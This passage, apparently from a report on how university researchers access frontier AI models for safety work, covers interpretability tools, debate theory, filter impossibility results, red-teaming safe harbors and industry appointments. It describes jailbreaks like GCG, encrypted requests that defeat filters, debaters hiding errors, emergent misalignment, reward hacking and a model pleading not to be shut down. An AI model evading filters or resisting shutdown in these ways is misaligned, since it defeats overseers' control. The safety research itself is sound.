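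Nothing else differed between the two runs, so the three neurons caused the change. But the example is meant to demonstrate software and uses only one prompt. Before claiming that these neurons control whether the model tells the truth, a researcher would have to try many prompts and compare the effect with that of three randomly chosen neurons. The researcher would also have to check whether the original three neurons' activations ever reach 10 in normal use, because an unnatural value can disrupt a model in ways that reveal little about how it normally works.

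Activation patching avoids unnatural values by copying activations from another run of the same model. Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researcher runs the model again with the names swapped, which makes the answer "John", and copies one activation from the second run into the first. If the answer shifts toward "John", that part of the model carries information about who should get the drink. The researcher can map where the information travels by repeating this at every layer and word.

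### Pythia and OLMo

Most companies that release weights publish only the finished model, which doesn't show when the model learned something or from which text. *Pythia* (2023), from a team led by the nonprofit EleutherAI, introduced a family of models for studying both. The models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same public text in the same order, so if a behavior appears in the largest model but not in the smallest, a difference in training data can't be the reason. The team also released checkpoints from throughout training. In one case study, it repeated the last part of training with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones to test how much the data contributed to gender bias.

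The Allen Institute for AI, another nonprofit, did the same for larger and more capable models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens and released with their data, code, checkpoints and training logs. *Olmo 3* (2025) added a reasoning model. Researchers can trace its written steps back to its training data, which can help show whether it copied a worrying behavior from that data.

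Earlier work had found that activations in language models can help predict the brain activity of people who take in the same text. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a brain-imaging study, examined how these predictions change during training. It compared ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, each trained on roughly 2.5 times as much text as the one before. As the model learned the formal rules of language, a difference emerged in how well it predicted activity in the two hemispheres. The researchers repeated the experiment on two Pythia models to check that the result was not specific to OLMo. The timing does not show that one change caused the other, and the study has no direct bearing on safety. A safety group could use the same design to find out when a model starts to deceive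 or flatter its users.

Researchers can also compare the stages of post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used OLMo models with 1 to 32 billion parameters at four stages: before post-training, after training on example answers, after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and in their final form. If a behavior first appears after the preference training, that stage is the likely cause. Outsiders who study a closed model usually see only the final form. The paper also lists the exact version of every file used, so another group that has downloaded the files can repeat the work on identical weights even if the developer retires the model.

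### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Academics often studied much weaker models than the open-weight ones they could have downloaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded how well the largest model in each performed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40%. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that hardware and engineering were part of the reason. Some researchers may also have preferred small models because experiments on them are faster and easier to interpret. The 184 papers came from a survey published in 2024, so the practice may have changed since.

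The same team built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to make large models easier to study. Northeastern University (2024) announced in May that the US National Science Foundation had granted the project $9 million. NDIF runs open-weight models on a supercomputing cluster at the University of Illinois and lets researchers inspect and change the models' activations remotely.

A researcher writes the experiment in ordinary code with a library called NNsight. Before running anything, the library records the steps as a graph (a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model) and sends it to NDIF. The server inserts these operations into the model's computation, runs both together, and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. In the example above, the researcher would send the instruction to set three neurons to 10 and get back the model's next word.

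Sending back only the results avoids transferring a lot of data. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has 32 layers and a hidden width of 4,096. At two bytes per number, its hidden states after every layer take up about 262 kilobytes per token, or 262 gigabytes for a million tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that NDIF features on its website, would need about 16 times as much.

Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model on NDIF because their experiments change the computation, not the stored weights. Anthropic's internal tool for similar work, Garçon, let users run arbitrary code, so each user needed a separate copy. In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF was faster than a researcher's own cluster for models with 3 billion parameters or more, because NDIF had already loaded the models and the cluster had to load them first.

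According to *The Fabric*, NDIF is free for researchers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Others can run NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF doesn't offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same design without revealing their weights, because researchers send their experiments to the model instead of downloading it. This would be a form of the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues described.

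### Whether findings hold for frontier models

The three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B do not correspond to the neurons with the same numbers in GPT-6 Astra, because separately trained models arrange what they learn differently. A method or a general claim may carry over, such as the claim that a few neurons can reverse a model's answer, but researchers have to test such a claim again on each new kind of model.

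Emergent misalignment appeared both in GPT-4o and in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters. This is encouraging because it shows that the behavior persists across a large difference in scale and that a small model can be a reasonable place to study it. However, it was first discovered in a frontier model, so it is not an example of academics predicting a large model's behavior from a small one. The cause might also differ between models, since two models can both give malicious advice after training on insecure code without having the same internal features.

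The GCG jailbreak carried over less well. It worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Closed weights can't explain the failure, since Llama's weights are open. Differences in post-training are a likely reason. Model size may also have contributed, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of post-training.

Size matters most for behaviors that depend on a capability. A model that can't plan several steps ahead can't carry out a complicated deception, so its honesty is weak evidence about a model that can. Reasoning creates a different problem. Changing three neurons may flip a small model's next word, but a reasoning model could write several thousand more words and correct the mistake before it answers. A company's product may also include filters that block some requests or replies, and an experiment on an open model's weights can't show how those filters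 would respond.

Academics can test for some of these differences without a closed model. They can compare OLMo's training stages to see whether a finding survives post-training, and compare its sizes to see whether the effect grows or fades between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. A clear trend across sizes makes it more plausible that the finding holds for a larger model, though a behavior may appear abruptly at a scale academics can't reach.

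### How far open models lag behind

The case that universities are shut out of frontier research is much weaker because open-weight models seem to be months, rather than years, behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points.

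The figure in months depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. Individual scores are also uncertain. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4, but Epoch AI's ranges for the two scores overlap.

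Open models lag further behind in some skills that matter for safety. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and a lag of about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning. In *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher*, Swift (2026), a lecturer at the Australian National University, puts the general lead of closed models at three to six months over the previous year and a half. Swift also cites a joint assessment by the British and American governments, which found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

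Even a lag of seven months is short compared with the time an academic study takes. A doctoral student who starts on the best open model today has full access to a system about as capable as the best closed one was several months ago, and will probably publish after both are out of date. Universities can therefore study highly capable models as long as companies keep releasing them openly. But they have no such access to the closed models that hundreds of millions of people use, which may have hidden faults that no open model shares.

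Downloading a large open-weight model is much easier than running it. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A typical university server might hold eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. A research group would need at least 13 such processors to hold the weights, and more memory for the activations. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the weights to 500 gigabytes, but the rounding slightly alters the model, which complicates research on its internals.

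Training takes far more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also keeps gradients and running averages of them. A trillion parameters would need 16,000 gigabytes, or 200 of the same processors. Training only an adapter takes much less memory, but the group still has to load the full model. A university may therefore have legal access to an open-weight model that it can't afford to study. NDIF partly helps by sharing the hardware, though the 405-billion-parameter Llama on its site dates from 2024.

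### Debate as a question in computational complexity

Theorists avoid these costs. One of their most developed lines of work concerns how a person could supervise an AI system that solves problems too hard for the person to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. All three worked at OpenAI, but other researchers needed only the paper to build on their idea.

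To study debate mathematically, they replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, the program can answer only the questions in a class called P. If one AI system may offer a proof for it to check, it can handle NP, which includes many questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. A debate adds an opponent. Alice, who argues for "yes", wins if

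∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In the formula, q is the question, H is the judge, and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the turns. It means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge decides for her. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

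Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. Bob asks for her count in each half. She gives the correct count of four for the numbers from 1 to 8, so she has to claim three for 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob picks that half and asks her to split it again. After a few more rounds, Alice has to claim that a particular number, say 15, is prime, and the judge can check that 15 is 3 × 5. A debate about the primes up to a billion takes about 30 halvings, and the judge still checks only one number.

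*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later showed that a judge would need to read very little of a debate. Alice writes down every step of a calculation, and Bob points to one step that he considers wrong. The judge reads the step's location and checks only that step. For a calculation with s simple logical steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The team included researchers from the University of Haifa, Rutgers University, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute.

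Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half contains the lie, but for a large enough range, no real computer could count the primes in each half. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018 and called the comparison with complexity classes only an analogy.

The assumption had a serious weakness. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, a recording of a post about tests with human debaters and judges, reports that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors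 into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but he can't tell which, so he can't show the judge where she is wrong.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presented a version of debate that an honest debater could win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters had to write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge, whereas in the original version they could skip most of it and focus on the disputed part.

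### The 2025 repair

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) found a way to keep the shorter debates. Bob gives a probability for each of Alice's claims instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses one claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains if she is right and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of his error.

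Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice gains nothing on average from hiding the error, because Bob has been honest about his uncertainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always use an amount of computation that is limited relative to Alice's to find estimates that she can't reliably tell from the truth.

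The repair requires a new assumption from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, that the argument is stable. This means that if each supporting answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Without this assumption, an honest Alice may be unable to win. For example, if all ten of her claims are true, Bob can still say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Each estimate is only 10 percentage points off, but he is completely wrong about whether all ten are true.

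For a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug show it to work. If two thirds of the studies show this, ρ is only 4 regardless of the number of studies, because a quarter of the favorable ones would have to be wrong to change the majority. Their method therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence than for those that rest on long chains of reasoning. An honest Alice with a fragile argument may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to gain, so the method errs on the side of rejecting true claims.

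Their main theorem compares the expected rewards of honest and dishonest debaters. If an argument has d levels of claims and supporting claims, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. An Alice whose answers are right a fraction a of the time can expect at most a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where η is an error that Bob can reduce with more computation. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an Alice who always answers correctly can expect at least 1/64, or about 0.0156, while one who is right 80% of the time can expect at most 0.0125 plus η. With five levels, the 0.0156 and 0.0125 are both 64 times smaller, so training has to detect a much smaller difference.

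The computation that Bob may need also grows very fast with the number of claims at each level, q. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten. This is a proven upper limit, not an estimate of the computation training would need, but because it is so high, the theorem doesn't yet show that the method is practical for arguments with many parts.

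The first version of the proof was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one claim is true given the others), and the main theorem didn't follow from that definition. Lijie Chen at Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun at the University of Texas at Austin found the mistake and fixed it by using the probability of each claim on its own. They are co-authors of the July 2026 version. The original team had worked at Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, but the three academics didn't need access to either organization's models to correct the proof.

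Both versions of the theorem assume that training finds a strategy close to the best one, and they guarantee good incentives on average, not a correct verdict in every debate. So neither shows that debate makes a real language model honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list unsolved problems, such as systematic errors by human judges and debaters who hide information in their claims. Experiments with language models as both debaters and judges have shown some positive signs, but mostly on standard question sets. In the 2018 paper's own experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels chosen by the debaters. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, which is encouraging, but the task is much simpler than judging whether an AI system's research plan is safe.

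### Theorems about what safeguards can't do

Other theorists have looked for limits on safety methods. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), most of whose authors work at universities, studies filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Companies rely on these filters partly because they can add or update them without retraining the model. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filters with only black-box access to the model can't guarantee its safety.

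Suppose a user encrypts a dangerous request so that a powerful model can decode it but a smaller, faster filter can't. The filter can't tell the request from a harmless one, so it has to block both or let both through. A filter as powerful as the model might decode the request, but it would cost about as much to run and would need the same good judgment the company wanted from the model.

The theorem establishes that some combinations of model and request defeat every efficient filter. It doesn't show that a particular company's filter is easy to beat, because a real attacker has to find a disguise that works on a real product. A filter that stops 99% of attackers may still be worth having. But a filter's success against known attacks, however many are tested, doesn't prove that no attack will succeed.

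*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) considers post-training that makes harmful outputs less likely without making them impossible. This is the usual situation because softmax uses exp(z), which is positive for every finite logit, so every token, and therefore every possible text, keeps some probability. In practice, the size of that probability matters much more than whether it is zero. If a particular dangerous answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a 50% chance, the whole text has a probability of about 6 in 10⁶¹, and nobody will ever see it by chance. An attacker who finds a prompt that raises each token's chance to 99% will get the text about 13% of the time. Experiments are needed to measure how hard such a prompt is to find, since the theory shows only that the text remains possible.

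The result on filters also does not rule out safeguards that use a model's internals, such as a probe that checks for signs of a dangerous request after the model has decoded it. University groups can develop and attack such probes on open-weight models, but only the developer can install one in a closed model.

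## 2024 and 2025: researchers ask for legal protection and deeper access

Testing a closed model for dangerous behavior often means breaking its developer's rules, unlike work on theory or open-weight models. Academics asked developers for legal protection for the testing they were already doing, and for deeper access to answer questions that this testing couldn't.

### What the terms of service forbid

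A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as asking it for malware or hate speech. The terms of service make the policy binding, so a company can sue anyone who violates it or close their account. A researcher can't measure how often a model will write malware without asking it to, and the request itself may violate the policy.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended outside testers' accounts during public-interest research. Most of the 23 authors worked at universities, and some had published jailbreaks themselves. They withheld most details to protect the suspended researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many cases there were or what the researchers had done.

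The one case they describe involved Midjourney, an image-generation company that they considered the most frequent offender. It repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who had reported that its images plagiarized existing work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney warned in its terms that if anyone's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

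OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, which made the risk hard to predict. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they waited for others to go first, shared findings only with close contacts, or chose milder topics. These accounts came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and they may understate the problem because they left out anyone the rules had deterred from testing altogether.

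Researchers also worried about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone for accessing a computer without authorization, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits for bypassing technical controls on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to jailbreaks. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite involve conventional security research, but they also note that OpenAI had accused the *New York Times* of hacking its products to gather evidence for a copyright suit. Most academics were probably more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

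For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse sets of attack prompts, 15 of them doctoral students. One student in the United States said OpenAI had cut off their lab's API access for violating its terms, because the lab's project required it to generate and evaluate harmful text. One case among 22 is weak evidence of how common such bans are, especially since the participants came from people with published datasets or papers, and someone whose project ended with a ban might never have published.

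### The safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Software companies already made such promises to people who looked for security flaws. Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to make promises that also cover tests for any behavior that a usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks and biased or hateful output.

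Under the legal part of the proposal, a company would promise not to sue and would waive any terms of service that prohibited the research. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid other people's private data, report flaws promptly, and then keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. The promise would cover only civil suits, so a researcher who generated illegal images could still face prosecution.

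A company could still suspend the account of a researcher it had promised not to sue, so the technical part of the proposal asked companies to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and to offer an appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. Longpre and colleagues also suggested that companies let universities or nonprofits decide who gets access. Each institution would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

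The legal protection would cover anyone who followed the rules, whatever their job. For the technical protection, Longpre and colleagues sketched a system in which researchers would register their names, API keys, affiliations, topics and timelines in advance. A company that flagged an account would look for a matching registration from a recognized institution. This system would suit university groups, but the hobbyists who found many of the early jailbreaks might get only the legal protection.

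Criminals might also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so a person who used a model to defraud someone would not qualify. This is a good answer for lawsuits, since a breach-of-contract claim would probably deter few criminals anyway. It is weaker for account suspensions, because a later review can't undo the harm if a company leaves a suspicious account open and the user obtains instructions for a weapon. Registration would exclude most impostors but not a dishonest member of a recognized lab. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these trade-offs need more empirical study.

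### How the companies responded

OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal in late January 2024 by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This explicitly includes university groups, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues don't date the ban on the student's lab, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI imposed it before or after this change.

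Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in March 2024 and found that the other six offered researchers less legal protection than OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its API if testers reported the harmful outputs. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had any visible way to appeal a penalty, and only Google and Inflection gave users some explanation of how they enforced their rules.

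### The case against relying on black-box audits

Even a tester with full legal protection sees only a closed model's outputs. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, meaning a structured evaluation that regulators or the public might rely on.

They argue that an auditor who can only send prompts can't rule out an undiscovered failure, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

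Auditors with white-box access have better ways to search for failures. They can run an attack such as GCG on the model itself, instead of developing it on an open-weight model and hoping it transfers. They can also fine-tune the model or attack its activations directly. A model that behaves safely when an attacker alters its activations has passed a harder test than one that resists adversarial prompts. But a failure under such an attack may be a false alarm, because there may be no prompt that produces those activations.

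Information about how a company built the model also helps auditors. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked and that would have been hard to discover by prompting the models. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should always disclose what access they had, and that audits meant to give more scrutiny need more access. They also warn that a weak audit can give regulators and the public false confidence.

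*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favorable to black-box access and treats it as the minimum that every audit needs. Black-box tests work on any model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are largely compatible, since this one also discusses when an auditor needs deeper access. A black-box test may be enough to show that a hiring tool treats two groups differently, but it is much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden dangerous ability.

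### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers worry that deeper access would let outsiders steal a model or reveal how it works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of each form of access on theft and misuse as an open question. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards, which they think could together reduce the risk of leaks to about what it is under existing practices.

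The technical safeguard is to give auditors de facto white-box access through an interface. The interface has to limit what it returns, because an auditor could reconstruct parts of the model from some combinations of weights and activations. Carlini and colleagues showed two months later that this was possible even with ordinary API outputs. Casper and colleagues suggest letting companies object to particular requests and having someone settle the dispute.

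Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the company in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues cite financial auditing as a model for protecting trade secrets, because confidentiality agreements, professional standards and conflict-of-interest rules let outsiders examine sensitive records. They add that companies already accept a comparable risk from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

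They cover cost in less detail. On-site work is expensive, and a company would have to pay engineers to build and maintain a secure interface. Sharing code and documentation would save auditors from repeating weeks or months of setup for fine-tuning. Universities wouldn't have to buy the hardware for a frontier model, but someone would still have to pay for its use.

Developers may also have less respectable reasons to refuse access. A thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code. According to Casper and colleagues, it gave no evidence for this. Still, the security problem is real. A paper by RUSI (2026), a British defense and security institute, covers the risks of giving evaluation companies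 and independent researchers access to closed models, and ways to reduce them.

### The research API

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, had proposed structured access as a way to keep safe uses of AI systems available while preventing dangerous ones. Bucknall and Trager applied the idea to safety research in 2023. They wanted each trusted researcher to have the minimum access a project needed, through a special "research API" with five features beyond those of an ordinary one:

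- information about which model is running, its size, its fine-tuning and its training data
- logits and a choice of sampling methods
- versions that stay available after newer ones appear
- fine-tuning, with details of how it works
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Each feature addressed a problem their interviewees had described. Seven of the twelve mentioned abilities that appear only in large models. One gave the example of asking a model to let *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then continuing the conversation with those letters. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled, so there was little point in studying how those models did it. With access to a family of closed models in several sizes, the researcher could have found the size at which the ability appeared.

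This proposal was more modest than the one Casper and colleagues made a few months later. Its five features don't include reading or changing activations, although Bucknall and Trager expected such access to become important if interpretability methods matured.

The proposals also differed on who should choose the researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted governments to create a program with an independent mediator, and asked companies for fast-track appeals when moderation blocked a researcher. Besiroglu and colleagues thought structured access could protect companies' intellectual property, but worried that it might favor already well-placed institutions.

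Existing company programs gave researchers reason to worry. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programs, and some applicants never received an answer. University groups can apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program for API credits, but the credits don't give them more control over the model. The credits do help with expenses. One doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that running enough samples for statistical significance got expensive.

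### What the EU code offers evaluators

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

For the most capable models, signatories commit to giving evaluators adequate resources. They also promise to give some independent evaluators free access after release, chosen by criteria that each company publishes. Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This resembles the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it applies to evaluators a company has accepted, who may not include a student with an ordinary account.

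The code doesn't specify how much access is enough. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make the requirement concrete by separating access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. An evaluator with generous access for three days may learn less than one with an ordinary API for two months. A university group with the right expertise and security could qualify under the code, but the company sets the criteria, and university departments may find the security requirements hard to meet.

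*Frontier AI Auditing* reported in the same month that, in practice, outside evaluators often had only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. Even this access could be unreliable. When their servers were busy, some providers switched to a weaker or compressed model without telling users. Some updated a model in the middle of an evaluation. An evaluator who doesn't notice may attribute one model's results to another.

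### Requests and results by late 2026

Companies were more willing to give academics free use and some legal protection than deeper access. In several respects, academics had less access to OpenAI's newest models in late 2026 than to its older models when they made these requests.

| What researchers asked for | What university groups had by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No lawsuits over good-faith testing | OpenAI's 2024 promise for academic safety research, and the EU code's protection for accepted evaluators |
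| Protection from suspension, with independent appeals | The EU code's protection for accepted evaluators, and some companies' own appeals processes |
| Stable model versions | Dated snapshots, which OpenAI may retire after as little as 16 months |
| Log-probabilities | None from GPT-6 Astra or Google's newest models |
| Fine-tuning | At OpenAI, existing customers only, with new jobs ending on January 6, 2027 |
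| Access to internals | Open-weight models; OpenAI's four embedded assessors include no university |
| Affordable use | API credits, and free ChatGPT for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions |

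## 2023 to 2026: joint appointments, grants and company partnerships

University researchers who needed more access than an API provided could also work for a frontier developer, accept its funding, or write papers with its staff. Most of the contracts are private, so the table gives only the usual terms.

| Arrangement | Access to models | Who decides on publication | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
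| Leave from a university | Internal, as an employee | The company | Usually the company |
| Part-time company post | Internal, for company work only | The company for its own projects, the professor for university ones | Depends on which job the work belonged to |
| Board seat | Briefings and documents | The board, which keeps its proceedings confidential | Seldom arises |
| Student internship | Internal, for a few months | The company | Usually the company |
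| Company fellowship | Often only public models and API credits | Varies, though many expect a paper | Varies |
| Sponsored grant | Usually an ordinary API account | The researcher, sometimes after the sponsor has commented | Usually the university |
| Co-authored paper | Through the company's co-authors | Both sides have to agree | The employers negotiate it |

Access to a company's models usually goes to the individual researcher and ends with the job. If a reviewer asks for another experiment after a doctoral student's internship has ended, only the company co-authors can run it. A professor who works part-time at a company can't share its model with students at the university, and may know confidential details about it that the students can't be told.

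### Five professors and their companies

In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal in mathematics and minutes later announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. He is on leave from Toronto, according to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026). A leave keeps a professor's post open, sometimes for years. Jared Kaplan, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, is still on leave from a physics professorship at Johns Hopkins (BCG, 2026).

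Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, has kept more of his university job. His website describes him as a Harvard professor, part-time since fall 2025, and a member of OpenAI's technical staff. His Harvard SEAS page also lists him as co-director of undergraduate studies for the spring. In fall 2026 he taught a course on AI alignment and safety. The lecture notes on his blog include a session with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, on grading and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the designer wanted). Few universities could offer such a session without a teacher who also works in the industry.

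Roger Grosse is an associate professor at Toronto and works on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Schmidt Sciences' page *Roger Grosse* lists both positions, along with a senior fellowship the foundation awarded him in 2024. CIFAR's page *Roger Grosse* also lists a research chair under Canada's national AI strategy. The chair was renewed in 2023 and was still listed in July 2026. Someone reading one of his papers therefore has to check whether the university, the company, the foundation or the public program supported it.

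Zico Kolter probably has the most formal power of the five, although his position doesn't involve running experiments on the models. He heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and helped develop the GCG jailbreak. OpenAI appointed him to its board on August 8, 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*, he also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which at the time made recommendations. A month later, Fortune (2024) reported that Kolter would chair the committee, that chief executive Sam Altman would leave it, and that it could now delay a launch until the company addressed the committee's safety concerns.

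By November 2025 the committee had four members. Kolter, its chair, declined to say in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025) whether it had ever stopped a release. He still chaired the committee in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed AI safety via debate, would join it. Kolter also has business interests in the field. Datadog's *Zico Kolter* lists him as a co-founder of Gray Swan AI, a security company, and as an expert at Bosch. An academic can clearly hold real authority over frontier models, but outsiders have little evidence of how Kolter has used his.

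Such dual roles existed before ChatGPT. In 2014 Google DeepMind hired seven founders of two Oxford start-ups, and three of them, all professors, kept joint positions at the university. The Korean journalist 이 reports in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원* that DeepMind also gave Oxford millions of dollars in research funding. In 2013, just before announcing that it was buying Geoffrey Hinton's start-up, Google donated $600,000 to his research group at Toronto. Professors disagree about whether joint posts have since become rarer. Some told Fortune (2025) that nothing had changed, while a New York University professor, Anasse Bari, said that competition for talent had reduced their number.

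### A paper that needed both sides

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues, is a good example of work that a university group couldn't have done through an API. The team wanted to know which training texts had most affected a given answer. Retraining the model without each text in turn would be impossibly expensive, so they estimated the effect of a small change in a text's weight in training:

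influence of text z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L(z, θ) is the training loss on text z. H, the Hessian, describes how the slope of the total loss changes with the weights. A positive influence means giving the text more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

H is the difficulty because it has a row and a column for every weight. For the largest model the team studied, with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. The team replaced it with an approximation made of much smaller pieces, building on a method that James Martens and Grosse had published at Toronto in 2015. Anthropic contributed the models, the training text and the computing. Grosse, Bae and Cem Anil, three of the main researchers, belonged to both Toronto and Anthropic. Their co-authors included Samuel Bowman, who had come to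 Anthropic from New York University.

One test looked for the training texts that most influenced a model's plea not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, these texts mostly shared words with the plea, while for the 52-billion-parameter model they tended to share its themes, such as an AI that wants to survive. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had lacked this kind of evidence on whether a model copies a worrying behavior or generalizes to it.

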